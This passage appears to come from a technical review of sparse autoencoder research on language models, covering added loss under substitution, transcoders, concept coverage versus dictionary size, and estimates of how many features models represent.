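The power law between error and added loss holds only for one layer at a fixed k. When Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with one value of k and then allowed many more latents to be active at test time, reconstruction error became much worse, but the model's predictions worsened less. In GPT-2 small, the damage to predictions grew steadily with depth, even in the last layers, where reconstruction error fell. The first token of a passage was also an exception. Its activation vector is more than ten times as long as the others in most layers, and its normalized error is low, yet replacing it with a reconstruction did unusual damage to predictions. Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer, and later tokens appear to direct spare attention to this vector, so a small relative error there can affect the rest of the passage.

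The SAE's design also affects how much loss it adds. At the same reconstruction error and number of active latents, TopK SAEs added less loss than the other designs Gao and colleagues tested.

### Results for newer open dictionaries

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's suite of SAEs, the largest recent open suite with a substitution test. It covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs have between 16,000 and 1 million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active per token. The team measured added loss on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, much longer than the 64-token passages in OpenAI's work. They plot results for the 1-billion-parameter model, where wider dictionaries and more active latents both improved performance.

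They also found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently added more loss than SAEs on the outputs of individual components, although the share of variance left unexplained was about the same. This is likely because the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, while an error in one component's output leaves the rest of the stream intact. For Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, however, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs on the residual stream preserved predictions better than SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. SAEs on the outputs of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that contain the model's neurons, also preserved predictions better than those on attention outputs, even though they reconstructed activations poorly in the 4B model's middle layers. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to added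 loss when comparing different parts of a model.

McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their SAEs on a combination of reconstruction error and KL divergence, so that training rewards latents that matter for the model's predictions. This fine-tuning can reduce added loss without adding latents, so a fall in added loss is not by itself evidence that a dictionary has become more complete.

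More data seems to improve loss recovered only slightly once a dictionary is fairly well trained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes tests of 64,000-latent SAEs on Qwen3-8B with about 86 active latents per token. Raising the training budget a hundredfold, from 5 million to 500 million, raised loss recovered from 98.4% to 98.9%. Given the conversion above, that half a percentage point might matter more than it appears to. But several other scores fell over the same range. The score for sorting texts into categories with a single latent fell from 0.703 to 0.669, and a score for avoiding absorption, in which narrow latents leave gaps in general ones, fell from 0.974 to 0.880. An automated interpretability score rose slightly, from 0.852 to 0.866. These results come from individual training setups, so small differences may be noise, but the other scores clearly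 did not all improve along with the predictions.

### Replacing many layers at once

All of these tests replace activations at one point and leave the rest of the model unchanged. To explain the whole model, the replacements would have to work at many points. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, came closer to this with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to compute an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing a single vector. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The team could then replace all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder while the attention layers ran as usual.

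Transcoders trained on a small 18-layer language model, with 300,000 to 10 million latents counted across all layers, matched the original model better as their size increased. With the largest, the replacement model's most likely next token was the same as the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses this figure to describe how well full replacement works.

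Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original model was correct but less than 80% confident, to exclude tokens that are trivial to predict. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are nearly certain. It is also hard to compare with loss recovered or the compute-equivalent, because a slight change in probabilities can reverse the order of two close candidates.

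Even so, the result shows how quickly small errors compound. The largest transcoder had an average normalized error of about 11.5%, much lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, with 88 active latents per token. If each of 17 layers independently preserved the top prediction 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it only half the time. In practice the errors are not independent. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations altered by its own earlier errors.

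The 50% figure applies only to the small model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalized error of 21.7%. That is three times as many latents as the small model's transcoder had, and nearly twice the error.

To study individual prompts, Ameisen and colleagues added the missing error back at every layer and froze the attention patterns. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly, by construction. They then changed some activations in both models and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalized error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. With larger dictionaries, the direction of the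 effects was slightly less faithful and the errors in their magnitude were worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that these magnitude errors come partly from how they froze the model's normalization steps.

A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes an experiment on a toy model whose computation was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary.

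### What a small added loss can hide

Like reconstruction error, average loss is barely affected by rare events. Suppose a model has some behaviour that matters on one token in a million, and an SAE destroys it completely, adding 10 nats of loss each time. The average loss rises by 0.00001 nats. If zeroing the layer adds 9 nats, a dictionary that recovers 99.99% of the loss still adds 0.0009 nats, as much as 90 such failures. Dangerous behaviour in a well-trained model is likely to be rare in ordinary text, so the test has little power to detect whether a dictionary covers it.

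Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. They could not find where the refusal began, because at almost every point in the scrambled text the main contributions came from reconstruction error rather than latents. They expected the transcoder to do badly on this prompt because it was unlike typical text. In other examples they found convincing mechanisms despite the errors, so a dictionary with a substantial loss gap can still explain particular behaviours.

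Substitution can even improve a model's predictions. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports this for SAEs in the early layers of diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. *ScopeSAE* (2026) examines how this can happen in its own design. For each token, the study compares the part of the activation that the SAE discards with the direction in which a small change would most affect the model's loss. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.01. This is weak evidence on its own, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are about as close to perpendicular. The study also split the discarded part into components parallel and perpendicular to the loss direction and added each back separately. It attributes the improvement to removing the perpendicular component. So even when substitution leaves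 the loss unchanged or lowers it, the SAE may have discarded real content, perhaps including information that the model would use several tokens later or in a different context.

A low added loss also shows only that the latents carry the information, not that anyone understands them. Gao and colleagues tested explanations of the latents on GPT-2 small. They automatically generated short token patterns to explain each latent, used these to predict when and how strongly it would fire, and ran the model on reconstructions built from the predictions. The explanations preserved more of the model's performance than a baseline that accounted only for pairs of adjacent tokens, and larger, sparser dictionaries did better. Token patterns are crude explanations, so the test understates what a good description could achieve, but it does measure how well the model performs when it relies on the explanations.

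## Capturing most of the concepts: from rarity to dictionary size

Concept coverage is the share of concepts on a chosen list, such as the chemical elements, that have their own latent. Reconstruction error and added loss don't measure it, but Templeton and colleagues did for their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Extending their results to concepts that appear once in a billion tokens implies a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

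### The coverage test

The test starts with a prompt that names a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". Templeton and colleagues took the five latents most active on the last token and had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each one fires on. A human rater then decided whether any explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. An explanation that gave Feynman as one example of a mid-20th-century physicist did not count, but one that included the phrase "especially Richard Feynman" just passed.

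Coverage rose with dictionary size, but even the dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, roughly 19 of 32. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. The team took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than the dictionary. That inference is reasonable, but the model may be able to list the boroughs without giving each one its own direction in the middle layer, where the team trained the dictionary. A borough could also be counted as missing because the generated explanation of its latent was too vague.

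A latent can pass the test without detecting its concept reliably, because it only has to fire on one prompt that names the concept. In a follow-up from July 2024, researchers at Anthropic measured how often latents fire when their concepts come up in ordinary text. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for their relevance to each of four concepts, including brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. The latents that the original study had presented as examples of these three concepts stayed inactive on most of the highly relevant snippets. The brain science latent, for instance, did not fire on any token of a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing.

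Other latents often covered the passages the first one missed, so several latents together seem to represent a broad topic. The researchers could not account for all the gaps, however. The fourth concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, appeared too rarely to test, even in a sample of about 20 million tokens.

### The frequency threshold

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They picked concepts that ranged from very common to very rare and that could be expressed by a single word with few other common meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its word, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

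The dictionaries almost always had a latent for elements that the text mentions often, but lacked one for elements it mentions rarely or never. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. It was just under one appearance in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary, which had about a million live latents, and just under one in 12 million for the largest, which had about 12 million.

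A concept's chance of having a latent rises gradually around the threshold, following an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents in the dictionary, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. This product therefore predicted coverage fairly well in all three.

### From one in a billion to a billion latents

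If a concept appears with frequency f per token, it has about an even chance of a latent once the dictionary has 1/f live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens therefore needs about a billion live latents. The total is larger because some latents are dead:

total latents = live latents / (1 − share dead)

If 65% of latents are dead, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, a dictionary would need nearly 2.9 billion latents to have a billion live ones. If 7% are dead, as in OpenAI's, it would need about 1.1 billion.

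Later papers sometimes state this more strongly than the evidence allows. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) says Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with billions of latents are needed to capture rare concepts reliably. But the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained had 12 million live latents, so the estimate of a billion is a more than 80-fold extrapolation. Even a billion latents would give a rare concept only an even chance of having a latent, and reliable coverage would take more.

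Chris Olah of Anthropic reached a similar figure by a different method in a short note from July 2024. A dictionary with about 13 million latents included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed there were at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood and inferred that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary, or over a billion. This is only a rough guess, because it applies a ratio from one city's geography to everything the model represents.

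Olah also suggested that models may have huge numbers of features for memorised text, each active extremely rarely. Under the frequency rule, a dictionary with a trillion latents, OpenAI's upper figure, would be large enough to include such features. A concept that appears once in a trillion tokens would occur about ten times in a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens.

Rare concepts also require more training data. If an SAE needs m examples of a concept to learn a latent for it, a concept with frequency 1/N requires m × N tokens. The data must therefore grow in proportion to the number of live latents, and training compute with the square of that number.

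Nobody has established the value of m. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary trained on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 per latent, and at that ratio a dictionary with a billion latents would need 2.5 trillion tokens. The premise also differs somewhat from what Templeton and colleagues found, because when they tuned for the lowest loss, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. A larger dictionary tuned this way would have fewer training tokens per latent, and so fewer chances to learn the rare concepts that justify its size.

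### Most occurrences or most concepts

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. If concept frequencies do too, and a dictionary learns concepts approximately in order of frequency, a dictionary ten times larger captures concepts ten times rarer.

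The same law shows how much depends on what "most of the concepts" means. Suppose a model represents a billion concepts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, and a dictionary has one latent for each of the m most common. The share of all concept occurrences that it covers is approximately

(ln m + 0.577) / (ln 1,000,000,000 + 0.577)

For 12 million latents this is 16.9/21.3, or about 79%, although the dictionary has latents for only 1.2% of the concepts.

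| Concepts with a latent | Share of all concepts | Share of all occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 0.002% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 12 million | 1.2% | 79% |
| 120 million | 12% | 90% |
| 500 million | 50% | 97% |

A dictionary of the size Anthropic trained in 2024 would already cover most occurrences of concepts in ordinary text, but it would need to be about 40 times larger to cover half of the concepts themselves. The share of concepts covered also depends far more than the share of occurrences on how many concepts the model represents, which is unknown. If it represented a trillion, the 12 million most common would still account for 60% of occurrences but only 0.0012% of concepts.

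Real dictionaries probably do worse than the table suggests, because they don't use every latent for a new concept. As a rough estimate, if each token expresses at most one concept of the kind in the frequency study, Zipf's law puts only about 560,000 of a billion concepts above the measured threshold of one in 12 million. Those 560,000 would make up about 65% of occurrences but less than 0.1% of the billion concepts. The other 11 million or so live latents must represent something else, perhaps phrases, grammar or (through feature splitting) narrower versions of concepts that already have a latent.

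### Weak points in the frequency rule

Everything above relies on three dictionaries from one layer of one model, the largest of which has about 12 times as many live latents as the smallest. If frequencies beyond the current threshold fell faster than Zipf's law predicts, there would be fewer rare concepts, and a smaller dictionary could reach a given frequency. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the rule would require about 480 million live latents if frequency were proportional to 1/n^1.2 instead of 1/n, and about 3 billion if it were proportional to 1/n^0.8. The three curves nearly coincide, which suggests that the exponent is close to 1 over the range the team measured, but it may differ beyond it.

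Published replications on other language models are hard to find. Some of the nearest recent evidence comes from vision models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses labelled bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, one of the study's concepts, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed them. The study attributes this to rarity, which left the SAE with too few examples to learn a dedicated latent. This single failure is consistent with the frequency rule but can't test its numbers.

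A larger dictionary can get a higher coverage score simply because it has more latents that might match a concept by chance. In the same study, the score for matching latents to concepts rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents even when the SAEs were untrained. With this baseline subtracted, one type of SAE scored best at only 512 latents. The test by Templeton and colleagues is less vulnerable to chance matches, since they considered only five latents per concept and required an explanation that singled out the concept.

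Counting words is a crude way to measure how often a concept appears. A search for a word with a space on either side misses plurals, words followed by a comma, translations, and descriptions that don't use the word. It also counts unrelated meanings, such as the verb "lead" when the concept is the element. If the search found only a third of a typical concept's appearances, the true threshold would be three times as high as the measured one, and a concept that actually appears once in a billion tokens would need 3 billion live latents. The problem is worse for concepts such as deception, which a text can convey without any particular word. The study's concepts were all concrete and easy to name, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to abstract ones.

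A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Twelve million latents form about 72 trillion pairs, so in principle combinations could specify far more than a billion concepts. On this view, a dictionary needs enough common latents to describe rare concepts in combination, rather than a separate latent for every concept.

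In practice, many combinations of latents are not usable. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines this in SAEs trained on embeddings of images and text, where it identifies a concept by several latents being active together. Requiring an additional latent can exclude real examples of the concept along with false ones. In very sparse SAEs, different latents may cover different parts of a concept, so requiring all of them misses many real examples. In denser SAEs, broad latents often fire together, and it may take many of them to pick out anything specific. A larger dictionary provides more latents to combine, but whether they combine well depends on how their directions and activations relate to one another. Someone looking for a rare concept would also have to know which combination identifies it.

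### Choosing the training text

The frequency study could not establish which dataset matters, the SAEs' training text or Claude 3 Sonnet's pretraining data. The two were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the SAEs' text matters, researchers can change a concept's frequency by choosing different text.

In an experiment described in September 2024, Anthropic researchers changed the SAE's training data but not the model. They had found few latents specific to biological weapons in their largest Sonnet dictionary. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text on biological weapons to the training data, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens. A concept's frequency in the SAE's training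 data therefore affects which latents the SAE learns, even when the model does not change. The researchers called the result preliminary and gave examples of the new latents but no coverage rate.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested a similar idea with dictionaries of only 16,384 latents on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a general web collection. They then trained an existing SAE further on this text and compared it with one trained further on the whole collection.

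They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent promoted most strongly, then grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency and calculated the share covered in each group. The SAE trained on selected text covered a significantly higher share of rare tokens, many of them specific to physics. This is indirect evidence about concepts, because it depends on which tokens a latent makes more likely, not on what the latent detects. The same SAE also preserved the model's predictions better on physics questions in a different format, so it had not just learned the layout of the papers.

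Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. Because rare concepts barely affect the average loss, they replaced the average over N examples with

(1/t) · ln[(e^(t·L₁) + … + e^(t·L_N)) / N]

where L₁ to L_N are the losses on the individual examples and t controls how much weight the largest ones receive. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but with t = 5 this formula gives about 2.86. SAEs trained this way were better at detecting rare concepts, at the cost of latents that allow less precise control. The frequency a concept needs may therefore depend on the objective as well as on the data and dictionary size.

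*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) tested larger dictionaries on medical text. It trained SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while some Gemma Scope latents active on the same material responded to the word "often" or to the articles "a" and "an".

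O'Neill and colleagues conclude from this that dictionaries of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but their evidence does not establish that. They did not check the latents against a list of medical concepts. Most of the text came from exam questions, so some of the gain may come from learning how such questions are written. With a million latents, the 49 million training tokens also come to only 47 per latent, compared with 2,500 in OpenAI's run.

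A general dictionary can also keep its existing latents and gain new ones for a chosen domain. Koriagin and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 1,024 latents and about five active per token, to reconstruct the first SAE's reconstruction error on text from that domain. They then added the two SAEs' outputs. The table shows the share of variance explained before and after the addition.

| Domain | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
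|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% → 72% | 55% → 70% |
| Russian text | 46% → 73% | 66% → 71% |
| United Nations debates | 69% → 77% | 67% → 76% |

Variance explained on general text changed by less than one percentage point. When the team instead retrained the whole Qwen dictionary on the United Nations debates, it explained 85% of the variance on the debates, but its share on general text fell from 72% to 52%. The large gains from so few added latents suggest that the missing structure was common within each domain. For Russian, that structure could include ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which are rare only in a mostly English collection. A small addition can therefore fill a large gap in reconstruction, but these results provide little evidence about coverage of the rarest concepts.

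The frequency rule suggests how many latents a specialised dictionary could save. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text, always within a subject that makes up one ten-thousandth of that text. In a collection devoted to the subject, it would appear once in 100,000 tokens. If the rule holds there, which nobody seems to have tested, about 100,000 live latents, rather than a billion, would give the concept an even chance of its own latent. Covering 10,000 such subjects would still take a billion latents in total, with the most common ones repeated in every dictionary. Specialised dictionaries therefore save latents only if researchers can leave out most subjects, which requires knowing in advance which ones matter.

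## How many features there are, and how many latents each one takes

The frequency threshold gives a dictionary size for a concept of known rarity. Another approach starts with the model and asks how many features it has and how many latents an SAE spends on each. The size then follows from

dictionary size = number of features × latents per feature ÷ share of latents that are live

Suppose a model has 500 million features and an SAE uses three latents for each. If 93% of the SAE's latents are live, the SAE needs about 1.6 billion latents in total. The live share is easy to measure, and in the large published runs it ranged from 35% to 98%. The number of features and the number of latents per feature are much less certain.

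### Counts based on the size of the model

Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. A commenter on the 2024 LessWrong forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* guessed that it was close in size to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose residual stream has dimension d = 8,192. The discussion produced three rough counts for a model of that size.

The first is d², or 67 million. The reader who proposed it cited theory and memorization experiments suggesting that the number of things a model can store is proportional to the square of its width.

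Dividing the model's parameter count by d gives 8.5 million latents. This assumes that a dictionary needs about as many parameters as the model it describes, and that each latent has d parameters. An SAE actually has about 2d parameters per latent, because each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, so the same reasoning could justify half as many latents.

The largest estimate is 500 million features, based on a guess that the model stores 6 billion bits of memorized information, at 12 bits per feature. The reader who suggested this estimate called 12 bits "probably a bit optimistic" and doubted that SAEs would work with so many latents and so few of them active.

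The table also applies the three formulas to a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and d = 16,384. It assumes that this model memorizes the same number of bits per parameter.

| Method | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| d² | 67 million | 270 million |
| Parameters ÷ d | 8.5 million | 61 million |
| Memorized bits ÷ 12 | 500 million | 7 billion |

The highest count is about 60 times the lowest for the smaller model and nearly 120 times for the larger one. Each method in effect assumes a different number of parameters per feature. For the smaller model, that number is about 1,000 under d², 8,192 under the second method and 140 under the third. For the larger model, it rises to about 3,700 and 16,384 under the first two methods but stays at 140 under the third, so the counts are further apart.

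The estimate also depends on the guess about the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. The post allows for up to 30,000 dimensions, which would raise d² to 900 million.

### How much a model can memorize

Six billion bits in 70 billion parameters is 0.09 bits per parameter. Experiments that fill a model with as much information as it can hold find much higher values. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts written as triples, such as a country, the word "capital" and a city.

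*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The team calculated how many bits a trained model's predictions would save when encoding its training data. As the dataset grew, the saving rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, and across the GPT-style models the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

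The measured capacity depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same general method but trains small transformers to memorize random labels, and finds only 0.78 bits per parameter. The table shows what each capacity would imply if every feature took 12 bits.

| What the model memorizes | Bits per parameter | Features, 70 billion parameters | Features, 1 trillion parameters |
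|---|---|---|---|
| Training text (the LessWrong guess) | 0.09 | 500 million | 7 billion |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 4.6 billion | 65 billion |
| Synthetic facts | 2 | 12 billion | 170 billion |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 21 billion | 300 billion |

The last three rows are upper limits. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorization of particular passages rose until the model was full, then fell as it learned general patterns. Companies train their models on far more text than the models could memorize, and the study mentions one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The LessWrong guess may therefore be closer to what a real model memorizes than the measured capacities are, although nobody in the discussion derived it.

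At 12 bits each, the trillion features in OpenAI's upper figure would take 12 trillion bits. Even at a ceiling of 3.6 bits per parameter, they would fill a model with 3.3 trillion parameters and leave no room for anything else. A dictionary with a trillion live latents would therefore probably have to use many latents per feature, unless features take far fewer than 12 bits.

The conversion from bits to features is the weakest step. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits, because the plausible years span roughly five centuries. The founding years of 10,000 museums would then take 90,000 bits, or 7,500 features at 12 bits each. But the model might instead have one feature for each museum and one for each year, about 10,500 in total, and store the links between them in its weights, with no separate direction for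 each pair. If it knew 20 such facts about each museum, the number of bits would rise twentyfold, but the number of features could stay almost the same. At 180 bits per feature (20 facts at 9 bits each), the 6 billion bits in the LessWrong estimate would make only 33 million features.

Li's main results give some support to the idea that stored knowledge grows with the number of parameters. He asked models 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and newer models were not significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use. A capacity-based count for a frontier model should therefore probably start from its total number of parameters.

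### How many features a model can compute with

Each layer of a model has to compute new features from old ones, which is more demanding than storing features in nearly perpendicular directions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of tasks, the number of features n neurons can compute grows at most in proportion to n²/log n, whereas the number they can represent grows exponentially with n.

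The simplest version of Adler and Shavit's argument is to count possible tasks. Suppose a layer has to move m features into a new order. There are m! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. Adler and Shavit also prove a bound of the same form for layers that compute which pairs of features are present together, and show that it still holds if the network makes some mistakes. The bound is weaker if the outputs can appear in any order.

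An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix with 2 bits per parameter holds 134 million bits, enough to specify any ordering of about 6.4 million features, or about a tenth of d². A whole model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bits each, could specify about 5 to 7 billion features across all layers if each feature takes 20 to 30 bits, which is log₂ m for a million to a billion features. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. In practice, the parameter count gives only an upper limit, because a network might not use all its capacity and the same feature might appear at many layers.

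*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks that compute with features in superposition, again by detecting pairs. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features, instead of being assigned to a single pair, and fires if at least two features in its subset are present. To detect a particular pair, the network averages the neurons whose subsets include both features. Other features rarely make these neurons fire when few features are present at once, and averaging keeps the interference small.

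A network of width d can compute on about d^1.5 features at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors, if it has additional layers to correct the accumulated errors. That is about 740,000 features for d = 8,192 and 2.1 million for d = 16,384. Adler and Shavit's own construction handles a number of features much closer to d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this higher capacity to a threshold after each stage, which turns approximate values back into zeros and ones.

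These results are for features that are either present or absent, with only a few present at a time. They describe how capacity grows with width, but leave out constants that could change any particular count many times over. Hänni and colleagues also count a feature only if some weighted sum of the activations is, on every input, within a small error of 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Under a looser definition, the sum only has to be higher whenever the feature is present than when it is absent. More features may meet that definition, but later layers cannot always combine them.

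The theory makes tens of millions of features plausible in one layer of a large model and billions possible across all its layers, but it can't be used to determine how many a trained model has.

### When latents accumulate on one feature

A model with 100 million features needs 100 million live latents only if an SAE gives each feature exactly one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath, examines when this is likely. It treats SAE training as dividing a fixed number of latents among the features.

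Suppose feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ latents. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss that remains when the feature occurs. The total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

and training looks for the division of latents that makes this sum smallest. For the losses to add up in this way, each latent must respond to only one feature, and different features must lie in perpendicular directions. The authors acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both conditions.

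In the simplest case, every feature is discrete, either absent or present at a fixed strength. One latent reconstructs a discrete feature perfectly, and a second adds nothing. The best allocation of n latents is therefore one to each of the n most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), the missing features have a combined frequency proportional to n^−α, and the reducible error follows the same power law. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many latents would cut this error to a tenth. This case fits the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet that dictionaries acquire concepts roughly in order of frequency.

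A feature manifold is a feature that varies along several dimensions. For instance, a model might represent the day of the week as a position on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, four latents were enough to cover it roughly. With more latents, all describing the same feature, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens.

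Suppose the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−β. Adding a latent there slightly reduces the loss on a feature that may occur often, while adding one for a new feature greatly reduces the loss on a feature that hardly ever occurs. Training favours whichever reduces the total loss more.

If all features are manifolds of this kind, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, n, when α is smaller than β. When β is smaller than α, it grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), and an increasing share of the latents goes to refining common features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary 60 times larger would yield only about 18 times as many features. The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a smooth scaling curve is consistent with either.

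A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

The arithmetic works out for β = 0.05, if the frequency of the most common feature counts as 1. One more latent on a manifold that already has 97 million lowers the loss by

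0.05 × 97,000,000^(−1.05)

or about 2 in 10 billion. A latent for the three-millionth discrete feature lowers it by 3,000,000^(−1.5), which is almost the same. With these exponents, finding 100 million features would take about 16 billion latents, and finding 500 million would take about 150 billion.

### Whether real dictionaries behave this way

Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs waste latents on this scale, because neither exponent is known for a real model. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between the 100th and 10,000th latents, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in the SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in the one with 32,000. They write that this implies an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matches one feature.

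That reading seems to be a mistake. In their model, frequency falls as i^−(1+α), so slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 correspond to an α of about −0.3 and −0.4. A negative α can hold only over a limited range of features, but within that range it would be smaller than any positive β, and latents would not pile up. Latents may also be a poor substitute for features, since one latent can combine several features or share a feature with other latents. As a more speculative alternative, Michaud and colleagues borrow exponents from language-model scaling laws, which would put α at 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study.

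β depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, on which every point is the same distance from the centre. In six to eight dimensions β was about 0.05, and high-dimensional spheres could take at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When the distance from the centre instead varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The latents then seem to act as a set of axes, with two latents per axis, one for each direction, because a latent can't be negative.

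Distance from the centre corresponds to how strongly a feature is present, and that strength seems to vary in real models. Michaud and colleagues call this variation probably the strongest argument against their concern. If the argument is right, an eight-dimensional feature would take about 16 latents rather than millions. They add that a manifold could ripple through many other dimensions, and they are unsure how an SAE would treat it.

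They also looked directly for crowding, since many latents covering the same low-dimensional manifold would have nearly parallel directions. In Gemma Scope SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbour that close. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary the team examined in detail, with 262,000 latents, all of these neighbours were dead, and many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. The team wonders whether the SAE began to cover a manifold during training and then lost one latent from each pair because of the sparsity penalty.

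An SAE trained on Inception-v1, an image recognition model, had more latents with near-parallel neighbours. These latents might cover a manifold, or they might be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage. All of these dictionaries have far fewer than 100 million latents, and latents would accumulate severely on a manifold only in very large dictionaries.

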